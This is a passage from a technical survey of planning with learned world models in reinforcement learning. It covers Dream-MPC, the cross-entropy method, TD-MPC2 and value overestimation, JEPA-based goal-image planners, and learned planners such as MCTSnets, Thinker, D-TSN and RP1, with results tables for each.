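The policy proposes actions, the model predicts their outcomes, the λ-return scores them and the planner selects among them, so Dream-MPC now has a full planning loop when it acts. It needs only 75 predictions per action, while PlaNet, which samples 1,000 action sequences and refines them ten times, needs 120,000. Dream-MPC still took 45 milliseconds per action, compared with 31 for PlaNet, because calculating gradients through the model is slow.

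Spieler and Behnke compared average scores on four Control Suite tasks:

| Task | Dreamer | Dreamer with Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 134 | 147 |
| Running cheetah | 751 | 836 |
| Hopping | 182 | 298 |
| Running walker | 575 | 632 |

The gain was 64% for hopping and about 10% on the other tasks. With three training runs per task, the acrobot result is well within the noise. The planner also chose the actions that generated the training data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of searching at test time from the benefit of learning from better experience.

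Their tests on another system, BMPC, do isolate search at play. BMPC builds on TD-MPC2, and its policy learns to imitate a planner. Spieler and Behnke took trained BMPC agents and compared the policy alone with the policy plus Dream-MPC, on eight tasks from each of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Policy alone | With Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite (average score) | 706 | 725 |
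| Meta-World, robot-arm tasks (success rate) | 83% | 79% |
| HumanoidBench, a humanoid with two hands (average score) | 428 | 874 |

Search made little difference on the first two benchmarks but doubled the score on the third, HumanoidBench. One HumanoidBench task has much higher scores than the rest, but the average over the other seven also doubled, from 187 to 377. The policy was still weak on many of these tasks, which fits He and colleagues' suggestion that search during play helps most when the policy has plenty left to learn. Planning further ahead did not reliably help, and on some tasks it lowered the score, possibly because the planner was relying on the model for more steps than it had been trained to predict.

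## Planners that search with a world model before each action

Dream-MPC adds a search to an agent that can already act without one. Other systems search before every action, both during and after training. They have to act quickly, so their searches usually stop long before the task ends, and the choice of action depends heavily on how they score the state where each plan stops. TD-MPC2 scores it with a learned value function. Several newer systems have no value function and instead score a plan by how close it comes to an image of the goal.

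### Model predictive control

Most of these planners use model predictive control (MPC), a method from control engineering. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that scores best in the world model over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. It carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Errors in the later steps of a plan do less damage because the agent replans before it reaches them.

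A robot's joint can turn by any amount, so the planner can't list every action as a Go program can. A common solution is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which keeps a bell curve for each action in the sequence and gradually narrows it:

1. Start with a mean and a spread for each action.
2. Sample a few hundred action sequences from these curves.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and score it.
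4. Keep the sequences with the best scores, called the elites.
5. Reset each mean and spread to match the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, then carry out the first action of the final plan.

Suppose a cart has to move 3 metres to the right in one action. The planner starts with a mean of 0 and a spread of 2, and samples the moves −2.6, −1.1, −0.3, 0.8, 1.7 and 2.9. The two that score best are 1.7 and 2.9, so the new mean is 2.3 and the new spread is 0.6. The next six samples might be 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.3. Now the best two are 2.8 and 3.3, which gives a mean of 3.05 and a spread of 0.25. The planner has moved close to the right answer using only the scores. The narrowing is also a weakness, because a planner that settles on a mediocre plan soon stops sampling very different ones.

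PlaNet, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), was an early planner of this kind that used deep networks. It learned a world model from camera images but planned in the model's compact states. This is fast because, as *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) explains, scoring an action sequence requires predicting only states and rewards, not images. On several control tasks, PlaNet performed nearly as well as the best model-free programs with 200 times fewer episodes. It scored each plan by its predicted rewards alone, and Hafner and colleagues suggested that future work could add a value function to account for rewards beyond the planning horizon. Dreamer added a value function but dropped the search, while TD-MPC (2022) uses both a value function and search.

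### TD-MPC2: a short search with a learned value at the end

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an improved version of TD-MPC. It has an encoder, which turns an observation into a hidden state z, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next hidden state. It also has a reward model R, a value function Q and a policy prior. The planner scores a sequence of actions by

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

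The horizon H is only three steps. In each of six rounds, the planner scores 512 sequences and refits its bell curves to the best 64, giving better sequences more weight. Robots with 20 or more action dimensions get eight rounds. The policy prior supplies 24 of the 512 sequences, and the search starts from the previous plan, moved forward by one step. With six rounds, this comes to about 9,200 model predictions per action, compared with PlaNet's 120,000.

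With such a short horizon, most of a plan's score comes from the value function. For example, the discount on the DeepMind Control Suite is 0.99. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, the three predicted rewards add up to 2.97 and the discounted value of the last state is 97. Overestimating that value by 5% for one plan would add about 4.85 to its score, more than all three rewards combined.

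A single loss trains the encoder, dynamics model, reward model and value function together. It trains the predicted hidden state to match the encoder's output for the real next observation, so the system never has to reconstruct an observation. The policy prior has a separate loss, which favours actions with high Q values and some randomness, and updates only the policy. The value function bootstraps from the action that the policy prior would take in the next state, even though the planner chooses the real actions.

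The original TD-MPC put no limit on its hidden states, and on some tasks its gradients grew until training collapsed. TD-MPC2 divides the hidden state into groups of eight numbers and makes each group add up to 1. Like DreamerV3, it predicts rewards and values as probabilities over a fixed set of bins.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks from four benchmarks, using the same hyperparameters throughout. It beat SAC, DreamerV3 and the original TD-MPC on each benchmark overall. On the hardest manipulation task, picking up 74 different objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the others failed to learn with the same amount of training. They also trained models of different sizes, each on recordings of 80 tasks, and the average score rose from 16 out of 100 with 1 million parameters to 71 with 317 million. The planner works only with continuous actions, so TD-MPC2 can't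 play Atari games.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from the search. Hansen and colleagues compared ways of choosing actions on three of the hardest tasks, but published the results as learning curves, without a number for the gain. Spieler and Behnke's tests of BMPC, a descendant of TD-MPC2, still give the clearest numbers, and they show a large gain from search only on HumanoidBench.

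### The planner collects the data, but the value function follows the policy

TD-MPC2 does badly on many HumanoidBench tasks. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, traced the problem to TD-MPC2's value function. They compared the function's estimates with the policy prior's actual returns over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopper with four action dimensions learning to stand, and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, they were 746% too high on one task and 2,159% on another.

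A model-free agent tends to correct its overestimates because it tries the overvalued action, gets less reward than expected and lowers the estimate. In TD-MPC2 the planner chooses the actions, so the agent may never try the ones the policy prefers. The training targets still depend on the estimated values of those actions, and errors in those estimates spread to other states through bootstrapping.

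Suppose a robot can leave a room by exit A, for a reward of 10, or by exit B, for no reward. Both exits are worth 0 once the robot gets there, but the value function wrongly gives B a value of 5. A planner that looks one step ahead scores A at 10 and B at 5, so it always leaves by A and never finds the mistake. A policy that compared only the values of the two exits would go to B, receive no reward and correct the estimate. When the robot starts in a different room, where the reward for going to A is only 2, the planner scores A at 2 and B at 5 and wrongly chooses B.

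Lin and colleagues argue that exploration rarely fixes this, because value errors build up over training and push the planner and the policy further apart. Their proof is only suggestive. It sets an upper limit on the performance gap between the two, but they acknowledge that the limit is loose. With a discount of 0.99 and a three-step search, it can grow more than 60-fold with each round of training. The measured overestimates are much stronger evidence than the proof.

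The search also reduces the effect of value errors. By their formulas, the maximum performance loss from a given value error is about a third as large with a three-step search as with a one-step search. This helps explain why TD-MPC2 does well on many tasks despite its inflated value estimates.

Their remedy adds a term to the policy's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)\,\bigr]$$

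The Q term favours actions with high estimated values, and the α term keeps the policy varied. The new β term favours actions that the planner was likely to take in the same state. The system stores the planner's final bell curve over actions, μ, with each real move. The policy then chooses more actions whose results are in the data, so the value function extrapolates less. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation.

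It reduced the overestimates on all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench's locomotion tasks. On seven difficult tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the average gain was slight and came mostly from the dog tasks. Lin and colleagues also tried a version whose policy learns only by copying the planner, without using the value function, and it did almost as well on the two tasks they tested. MuZero's policy has always learned by imitating its search, which may have reduced this problem in MuZero.

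Bringing the policy closer to the planner may not be enough. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) starts from Lin and colleagues' system and changes the value function's training target, the policy's loss, and the value the planner uses at the end of each plan. It does not change the world model or the search procedure.

### World models trained without a task

TD-MPC2's world model learns partly from rewards, so it needs a task to train on. Other researchers train a world model without rewards and add a planner afterwards. Many of them use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which an encoder turns images into hidden states and a predictor learns to predict the next hidden state. Like TD-MPC2, these systems don't reconstruct the image. Like DreamerV3, they have to stop the encoder from giving every image the same state, for example by adding a loss that keeps the states varied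 or by freezing the encoder.

*DINO-WM* (2024) uses a frozen encoder that had already learned general visual features. Given the same starting image and different goal images, its planner produces different routes without retraining.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the idea to real robots. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a version called V-JEPA 2-AC on fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to predict the results of a robot's actions. This version could plan grasping and moving tasks for robot arms in places it had never encountered, with no reward and no training on those tasks, but people had to supply intermediate goals.

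*LeWorldModel* (2026) learns its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels. RP1, another system for planning with such models, also learns the planner.

None of these three models comes with a value function or a reward model. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel encode the goal image and use CEM to find the actions whose predicted final state is closest to it. The cost of a plan is the squared distance

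$$\text{cost} = \lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

where ẑ_H is the predicted hidden state at the end of the plan. One model can therefore serve any goal that someone can photograph. The training loss, however, only asks the hidden states to be predictable. It doesn't require that states a few moves apart are close together, or that states many moves apart are far from each other.

### A wall and a doorway

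Even accurate distances can mislead a planner. Suppose a thin wall divides a room. A robot stands 1 metre from the wall, and its goal is directly opposite, 1 metre from the wall on the other side. The only door is 8 metres along the wall from that point, and the robot moves 1 metre at a time. The goal is 2 metres away in a straight line but about 16 metres away through the door.

If a planner has a perfect world model but a short horizon, and scores plans by straight-line distance to the goal, it will drive the robot up to the wall, 1 metre from the goal, and leave it there, because every step towards the door increases that distance. The planner has to look 16 moves ahead to find a plan that ends less than 1 metre from the goal. If it scored plans by walking distance instead, looking one move ahead would be enough, because a step towards the door reduces that distance from 16.1 metres to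 15.1 and a step towards the wall barely changes it.

A value function for reaching the goal measures something like walking distance. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) show that the problem also arises without walls. When the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, successful routes often move away from the goal first.

GRASP, a planner by Psenka and colleagues, adjusts both the actions and the states along the route, using gradients from the world model to make them consistent. On its own, this method can produce a straight route through a wall. It can also find tiny changes to a state, meaningless in the real world, that make the model predict that the goal is one step away. GRASP adds random noise to the states so that the search can escape bad routes, and blocks the gradients that lead to the false shortcuts.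 Psenka and colleagues report success rates up to 10% higher than other planners at long horizons, in less than half the computing time.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, changed the distances instead. They trained the encoder so that the distance between two hidden states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other, at 1 per step. In effect, the distance becomes a value function with its sign reversed:

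$$V(s,g) = -\lVert E(s) - E(g) \rVert, \qquad \text{target} = -1 + \gamma\, V(s', g)$$

Here E is the encoder, g is the goal and s′ is the state that followed s in the data. This is an ordinary bootstrapped target, and it applies until the agent reaches the goal. The loss penalises estimates that are too pessimistic much more heavily than those that are too optimistic, so the encoder can learn how long a good route takes from recordings of an agent that moved at random. In a random environment, the same loss would produce estimates that count lucky outcomes as if the agent could bring them about at will.

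They tested this on a room with a randomly placed wall and door, where the agent had to reach the other side, and on small mazes that the model had not seen in training. The table shows how often the planner reached the goal:

| What trained the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (standard JEPA) | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value loss | 63% | 94% | 49% |
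| Value loss, one-way distances | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value loss, one-way distances, plus prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

With one-way distances, the trip from A to B can be longer than the trip back. The gains on the wall tasks are probably real, since each figure comes from 200 tests. The maze figures come from only 80 tests each, so a difference of nine points could be due to chance.

In the last row, training the encoder on the value loss alone and then fitting the predictor worked better than training everything at once in all three settings. This goes against the idea that parts fit together better when they are trained together.

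The best method still failed on more than a third of the mazes. Destrade and colleagues attribute these failures to distant goals, because discounting flattens the value function far from the goal. With a discount of 0.9, for example, moving from 10 steps away to 9 improves the value by 0.39, but moving from 40 steps away to 39 improves it by only 0.016. Small errors in the encoder can easily hide the smaller difference.

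### Better predictions don't always make better plans

Researchers usually train world models to predict accurately, but planners use them to choose actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nathan Lambert and colleagues, 2020) named this mismatch and pointed out that a model's prediction score does not necessarily correlate with how well a controller performs when it uses the model. Value equivalence is one response, since it requires a model to be right only about values. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many others.

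Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how the location of a model's errors affects planning in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe each state, six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as a colour or a wandering object. They added noise to predictions from the world's true rules, either in the numbers that matter or in the distractions. Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors were in the distractions, and 37% of the time with the one whose errors were mostly in the numbers that matter.

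Across 55 models, total error had a weak rank correlation with success (−0.25), while error on the relevant numbers alone had a correlation of −0.84. Which errors matter depends on the task. When the researchers changed the rules so that the colour determined which goal was safe, the ranking of the models reversed. This is a difficulty for world models that are trained before the task is chosen.

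The size of the effect is partly due to the planner's perfect value function. That function ignored the distractions, so errors in predicting them could not affect the planner's choices. In most real problems, nobody knows in advance which parts of the state matter, and the researchers' attempt to estimate this from a learned model did not work.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, continued training LeWorldModel and DINO-WM in three different ways on several tasks and checked whether the planner's choices improved. To make the comparison fair, they saved 128 candidate plans from the planner's last round in each situation and ran every one in the simulator. All versions of a model then chose among the same plans, whose results the researchers already knew.

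Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, by up to 23%, but the choices improved significantly in only seven. A 23% reduction in DINO-WM's error on the block-pushing task closed half the gap between the model's choices and those made with the true outcomes. The same reduction in LeWorldModel's error on a task with a robot arm and a cube did not improve its choices. The extra training changed 80% of the choices on that task, with 13% getting better, 16% getting worse and no difference for the rest.

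This is because a planner only compares plans. Suppose plan A would end 2 metres from the goal and plan B would end 3 metres from it. If the model overestimates both distances by 5 metres, it predicts 7 and 8, and the planner still chooses A. If the model predicts 2.6 for A and 2.4 for B, its predictions are far more accurate, but the planner chooses the wrong plan. In Lu and colleagues' tests, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the errors came from mistakes shared by all the plans in a situation. Training can remove a lot of this shared error without changing any decision.

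They also checked how often a misleading distance to the goal caused the bad choices. Across all combinations of model and task, wrong predictions caused bad choices in 28% to 94% of situations, and a misleading distance did so in 0% to 20%. But the test may undercount the doorway problem. All the candidate plans came from the last round of a search that had already used distance to the goal, so a route that starts by moving away from the goal may not have been among them.

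### Planners exploit errors

If many plans are about equally good and the model's errors are random, the planner picks the plan that the model overrates most. If the errors follow a bell curve, the most overrated plan is rated too high by an average of 1.5 standard deviations among ten plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. A longer search therefore finds both better plans and larger model errors. In Lu and colleagues' tests, choices based on the true outcomes kept improving as they added candidates, while choices based on the model's predictions levelled off.

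Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that better average accuracy does not prevent this, because the failures happen at the points the planner selects. They find that recent work on video-based world models rarely measures these failures.

One defence is to penalise plans on which several models disagree. Lu and colleagues scored each plan with three copies of a model from separate training runs, averaged the scores and added a penalty for disagreement. On the block-pushing task, LeWorldModel's success rate was 88.0% before the extra training, 89.6% with one retrained copy and 92.0% with three. Giving the single copy three times as many candidate plans produced 89.3%, so the gain from three copies did not come from considering more plans. However, planning with three copies is slower. With DINO-WM on a task with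 a wall, one planning call took 74 seconds with three copies and 24 seconds with one.

Hansen and colleagues had tried something similar on a TD-MPC2 model for 80 tasks, lowering a plan's score when the model's value networks disagreed. A moderate penalty raised the model's average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but a penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 44.1. As with MBPO, this kind of defence can't detect mistakes that all the networks share.

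### How much search is worth its cost

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much they could shorten the search without losing performance. The standard planner for these models samples 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 per planning call. For each model and task, they started with a small search budget, compared it with the full search on the same episodes, and increased it until they were confident that any loss in success was within a set tolerance.

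The table compares success rates for LeWorldModel and for INTACT, which learns to suggest actions and then searches near its suggestions. The brackets show the share of the full search that each reduced search used:

| Task | LeWorldModel, full | LeWorldModel, reduced | INTACT, full | INTACT, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 85% | 88% (50%) | 95% | 94% (27%) |
| Moving a cube | 71% | 74% (13%) | 98% | 100% (3%) |
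| Reaching with an arm | 82% | 82% (80%) | 85% | 100% (3%) |
| Moving between two rooms | 91% | 91% (30%) | 100% | 100% (3%) |

INTACT needed only a 3% budget, a single round of 300 sequences, on three of the four tasks, presumably because its suggested actions were already good. LeWorldModel has no policy to suggest actions and needed between 13% and 80%. Reducing the search sometimes hurt performance. A faster variant of LeWorldModel fell from 95% to 89% on the block-pushing task with 27% of the search.

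On the reaching task, INTACT did 15 points worse with 30 rounds of search than with one. Li and colleagues do not explain this, but a planner that exploits the model's errors would produce the same pattern. LeWorldModel scored 91% on the two-room task, which shows that planning by distance to a goal can work even when the agent has to find a door. Its planner looks 25 steps ahead, which may be enough to reach the other room.

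The reduced planners often chose different actions from the full ones. On one set of block-pushing episodes, INTACT succeeded 96% of the time with either 2,400 or 9,000 sequences, but took different routes. Much of the remaining computation was unnecessary, because the standard planner encodes the current and goal images again in every round although neither changes. Encoding them once made a 30-round search about 2.5 times faster in one test without changing its choices.

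## Systems in which the planning procedure is itself learned

Engineers wrote the search rule by hand for TD-MPC2 and the planners that aim for a goal image, but some researchers have tried to train parts of such a rule. Their earliest networks copy the structure of a known planning algorithm, so training only has to set the parameters. Later systems leave more to training, such as which futures to imagine, how to interpret them or how to revise a plan.

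### Networks shaped like a planning algorithm

Value iteration is a classical planning method that applies the Bellman equation to every state, over and over, until the values settle. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that on a grid each round amounts to one layer of a convolutional network, the kind used for images, which applies the same small filter at every position. Each round of their network computes

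$$Q_a(s) = \sum_{\delta}\bigl(W^R_{a,\delta}\,R(s+\delta) + W^V_{a,\delta}\,V(s+\delta)\bigr), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q_a(s)$$

where s is a square, δ runs over the 3-by-3 block around it, and R is a map of rewards that another part of the network draws from the image. The learned weights W give each action its own filter.

In the five-square corridor, each round carries the reward one square further, so it reaches square 1 after four rounds. Tamar and colleagues therefore set the number of rounds in proportion to the size of the map. They also chose the grid, the size of the filters and a rule that passes on only the values for the robot's current square. The network learned its weights from examples of optimal moves. They report that it did better than ordinary networks on unseen maps.

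With a shared filter, every action has the same effect everywhere on the map, as *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) adds that every action is allowed in every state, which causes problems. A wall can't block a move in such a network, so the reward map has to make the wall's squares unattractive instead.

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that also learns its own states. The network encodes an image as a hidden state, then repeatedly predicts the next hidden state, a reward, a discount and a value. It combines these into one estimate, much like Dreamer's λ-return, using learned weights to determine how many steps count. Training optimizes only the accuracy of the final estimate, so one model step can cover several moves in the world.

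The predictron learned to predict a fixed policy's path through random mazes almost perfectly. It built up each path in order from the starting square, although it was trained only on complete paths. Fixing its internal rewards at 0 and its discounts at 1 turned it into an ordinary recurrent network and made its predictions much worse on harder tasks. But the predictron never chooses an action, so it has no selection step.

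TreeQN (2018) chooses actions using a learned world model. It tries every sequence of actions to a fixed depth and passes the best values back to the root. Mittal, Kang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Search from Demonstration Sequences*, explain that trying every sequence keeps the tree shallow, because memory use grows exponentially with depth. With four actions, a tree of depth 2 ends in 16 states and one of depth 10 in over a million. The tree always has the same shape, so TreeQN doesn't learn where to search.

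### Learning to interpret rollouts

Imagination-Augmented Agents (I2A) combine a simple search with a network trained to interpret its results. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) trained a world model on the experience of a partly trained model-free agent, then froze it. Before each move, I2A simulates one rollout, usually five steps long, for each possible first action. A small policy trained to imitate the agent's choices picks the remaining actions in each rollout.

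A recurrent network called the rollout encoder turns each rollout into a list of numbers. I2A chooses its move from these lists and from the output of a model-free network that processes the current screen. The encoder does not have to add up the predicted rewards, as a conventional planner would.

In Sokoban, I2A solved 85% of levels, while a standard model-free agent solved under 60% and a larger one solved 70%. I2A did far worse when its world model returned the current screen as its prediction, so the extra computation alone does not explain its advantage.

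Weber and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a fixed rule that summed each rollout's predicted rewards and final value. This version did about as well as the standard agent when the world model was accurate, but its performance collapsed with a deliberately poor model, while the full I2A did as well as before. They infer that the encoder had learned to ignore the later parts of a rollout, where errors accumulate.

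I2A also needed only about 1,400 predictions per level to solve 87% of levels, compared with 25,000 for Monte Carlo tree search. The designers still fixed the number of rollouts, their length and the way I2A picks actions during them. A follow-up paper, *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calls the best way to pick those actions an open question.

### Learning where to search

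*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) keeps the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but replaces its formulas with learned networks. Each state in the tree stores a list of numbers instead of a visit count and an average value. One network fills in the list for a new state, another updates it on the way back up the tree, and a third uses it to decide which branch to follow. A fourth picks the move from the list at the root.

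The choice of branch is discrete, so no gradient passes through it. Guez and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method that makes random choices more likely when they lead to good results. With 25 simulations per move, it is hard to tell which choices helped, so they judged each simulation by how the loss changed from just before it to the end of the search.

For example, suppose the loss is 1.2 after the first simulation, 0.7 after the second and 0.9 after the third. Judging every choice by the final loss would give all three simulations the same credit. The new method credits each simulation with the loss just before it minus the final loss, so the second gets 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 and the third gets 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Giving more weight to immediate improvements helped further.

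With 25 simulations, the trained MCTSnet solved 84% of Sokoban levels. Conventional tree search with 25 simulations solved about 30% using a learned value function, and about 65% using both a learned value function and a learned policy. Even an MCTSnet that chose branches at random did reasonably well, so much of the gain came from the richer statistics.

MCTSnet's designers supplied much of the procedure. The search used the real rules of Sokoban and added one new state per simulation, as ordinary tree search does. The correct moves for training came from a conventional search with about 2,000 simulations per move, so MCTSnet may partly have learned to compress a longer search. The update network also needed a gate that could block new information, because a plain network became unstable with more than 25 simulations.

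### Thinker: imagining as an action

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent decide what to imagine. The agent gets 20 steps for each real move. It uses the first 19 to try actions in a world model, where it can return to the real position at any time, and the last to make its move in the game. An ordinary model-free algorithm trains the agent on real rewards only, so it gets no reward for exploiting errors in the model. The world model is trained during the same run, with separate losses.

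After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same algorithm without the world model. On Atari, its median score was 261% of the human level, compared with 102% without the world model. In Sokoban, the agent learned to stop imagining a sequence of moves once it led to a position that could not be undone. But DRC, a network that was not given a planner, solved 93% of Sokoban levels with the same amount of experience, so the explicit world model gave only a small advantage in that game.

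Thinker's designers fixed the number of imagined steps and made the agent return to the real position after at most five moves. They also gave the agent a summary of the tree, with visit counts and the average and best returns for each action, and a basic policy and value estimate for each imagined state.

Chung and colleagues found that, to learn to plan, the agent needed either the visit counts and returns or a memory, which let it learn to summarise the rollouts itself. An agent with a memory still failed when they removed the basic policy and value estimates along with the visit counts and returns. In these experiments, reinforcement learning didn't discover planning without a rough guide to which states were good, even though the agent could query a world model and was rewarded for good moves.

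### Training through a best-first search

The Differentiable Tree Search Network (D-TSN) goes back to a search rule that engineers chose, but trains its encoder, world model, reward model and value function together through that search. The search is best-first, meaning it always extends the most promising state found so far. D-TSN scores each candidate state by adding the predicted rewards on the way there to the state's estimated value. After a fixed number of expansions, it passes the best values back to the root.

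Gradient descent has trouble training a search that always expands the highest-scoring candidate. A tiny change in the weights can change which candidate scores highest, so the search builds a different tree and the loss jumps. The gradient reflects only smooth changes in the loss, so it does not account for these jumps.

Mittal and colleagues solved this by choosing the candidate at random, with probabilities from the softmax function, which favours high scores. Suppose expanding A would lead to a loss of 0.2 and expanding B to a loss of 1. A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.1, so a strict rule expands B. If training raises A's score past B's, the strict rule's loss suddenly drops from 1 to 0.2. With softmax, A has a 47.5% chance and the expected loss is 0.62. Swapping the two scores lowers it to 0.58, and it changes smoothly in between. D-TSN trains on this expected loss, whose gradient is

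$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} (L_T - L_{t-1})\,\nabla \log \pi(n_t) \;+\; \nabla L_T\Bigr]$$

Here τ is the tree, n_t is the state chosen at expansion t, π(n_t) is the probability of choosing it, and L_t is the loss after t expansions. The sum adjusts the probability of each choice, using the same credit rule as MCTSnets. The last term improves the numbers in the tree the search built.

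They tested D-TSN on a grid where a robot has to leave a central hall and reach a goal. All methods learned from the same 1,000 recordings of halls with two exits, then also faced halls with one exit, which require longer plans. The table shows the success rates:

| Method | Two exits | One exit |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free Q-network | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| TreeQN | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Best-first search, parts trained separately | 93.2% | 86.9% |
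| D-TSN | 99.0% | 99.3% |

The gap between separate and joint training widened with deeper search. In halls with one exit, raising the number of expansions from 10 to 50 lowered the separately trained system's success rate to 80.4%, while the jointly trained D-TSN reached 99.6%. This is probably because D-TSN's value function and world model were trained jointly on the states the search reaches, and the other system's were not.

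The random choice of state mattered less than the theory might suggest. Without the gradient for that choice, D-TSN still succeeded 97.7% of the time in halls with one exit. Its success rate fell to 91.1% without the extra losses that train the world model to match real states and rewards.

Training through the search also mattered little when the rules were already known. In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers, Mittal and colleagues used the true rules and a language model as the value function. When tested with eight expansions, the version trained with one expansion and the version trained with eight both solved 38% of problems. D-TSN has so far worked only with deterministic worlds and a limited list of actions.

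### RP1: learning how to improve a plan

RP1 learns to turn one plan into a better one, a step that the cross-entropy method (CEM) performs by sampling. Sommer and Schilling describe it in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (preprint, August 2026), a single small study by the start-up Pantheon Industries with ETH Zürich.

RP1 has three parts, which learn mostly in sequence:

- **A world model**, trained without rewards and then frozen. The study uses LeWorldModel and a similar model called PLDM.
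- **A critic**, which estimates how many steps separate a state from the goal. It learns from recordings by bootstrapping and continues on its own loss while the planner trains.
- **A planner**, a small network with about 460,000 weights on the largest task.

The planner starts with a plan of zeros for the next 25 actions, and revises it eight times. Each time, the world model predicts where the plan leads and the critic estimates the remaining distance v. RP1 also calculates the gradient g, which gives the effect on v of a small change in each action. The planner network f then outputs a change to the plan:

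$$\mathbf{a}_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathbf{a}_k + f(\mathbf{a}_k, v_k, \mathbf{g}_k)\bigr)$$

Clipping keeps actions within the range seen in the recordings. The network receives no direct description of the current state or goal, so it has to learn to improve plans rather than memorise which action suits which situation.

This can save computation. Suppose a cart has to move 3 metres in one action, and the critic returns the remaining distance v in metres. The gradient is −1 however far away the goal is, so gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.5 needs six revisions of the action, and would overshoot a goal at 2.8 metres. A network that also takes v as input could learn to change the action by exactly v and so need only one revision.

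Sommer and Schilling train the planner by passing gradients back through the frozen world model to lower the critic's estimate for the final plan and, with a smaller weight, its average estimate over all eight revisions. Training uses no examples of good plans or of another planner's updates. They did supply the loop, the number of revisions, the length of the plan and the gradient, which already points towards a locally better plan.

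### The TwoRoom results

TwoRoom is the task of moving between two rooms through a doorway. The goal is 25 or 100 steps away, but every planner looks only 25 steps ahead, so in the longer version the final score has to represent most of the journey. Sommer and Schilling tested three conventional planners, scoring plans either by distance to the goal in the hidden states or with RP1's critic. Besides CEM, these were MPPI, which also refines random samples, and Adam, which improves plans by gradient descent. They also tested DMPO, which learns corrections to MPPI, and L2O-MPC, which learns to imitate a larger MPPI search. The table shows success rates:

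| Planner | Score | Rollouts per decision | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps | PLDM, 25 steps | PLDM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Distance | 9,000 | 84.0% | 13.3% | 93.3% | 52.0% |
| CEM | Critic | 9,000 | 100.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% | 49.3% |
| MPPI | Distance | 9,000 | 70.7% | 20.0% | 64.0% | 33.3% |
| MPPI | Critic | 9,000 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Adam | Distance | 3,000 | 94.7% | 24.0% | 90.7% | 42.0% |
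| Adam | Critic | 3,000 | 96.3% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 53.0% |
| DMPO | Critic | 256 | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 44.0% |
| L2O-MPC | Critic | 256 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.3% | 46.7% |
| RP1 | Critic | 9 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.0% |

On LeWorldModel at 100 steps, most of the improvement came from the critic, which raised CEM from 13.3% to 73.0% without any change to the search. RP1 then reached 99.3%. L2O-MPC did nearly as well, which suggests that learned updates help in this setting even when they imitate a conventional planner.

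On PLDM at 100 steps, the critic helped MPPI and Adam but not CEM, where the 2.7-point difference is within the noise of 150 test episodes. RP1 reached 94.0%, and no other planner passed 54%. Sommer and Schilling do not explain this. One possibility is that a search over thousands of plans finds errors in the model or critic that are specific to one situation, whereas RP1's network has to learn an update that works across many.

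### Why accurate predictions don't fix distances

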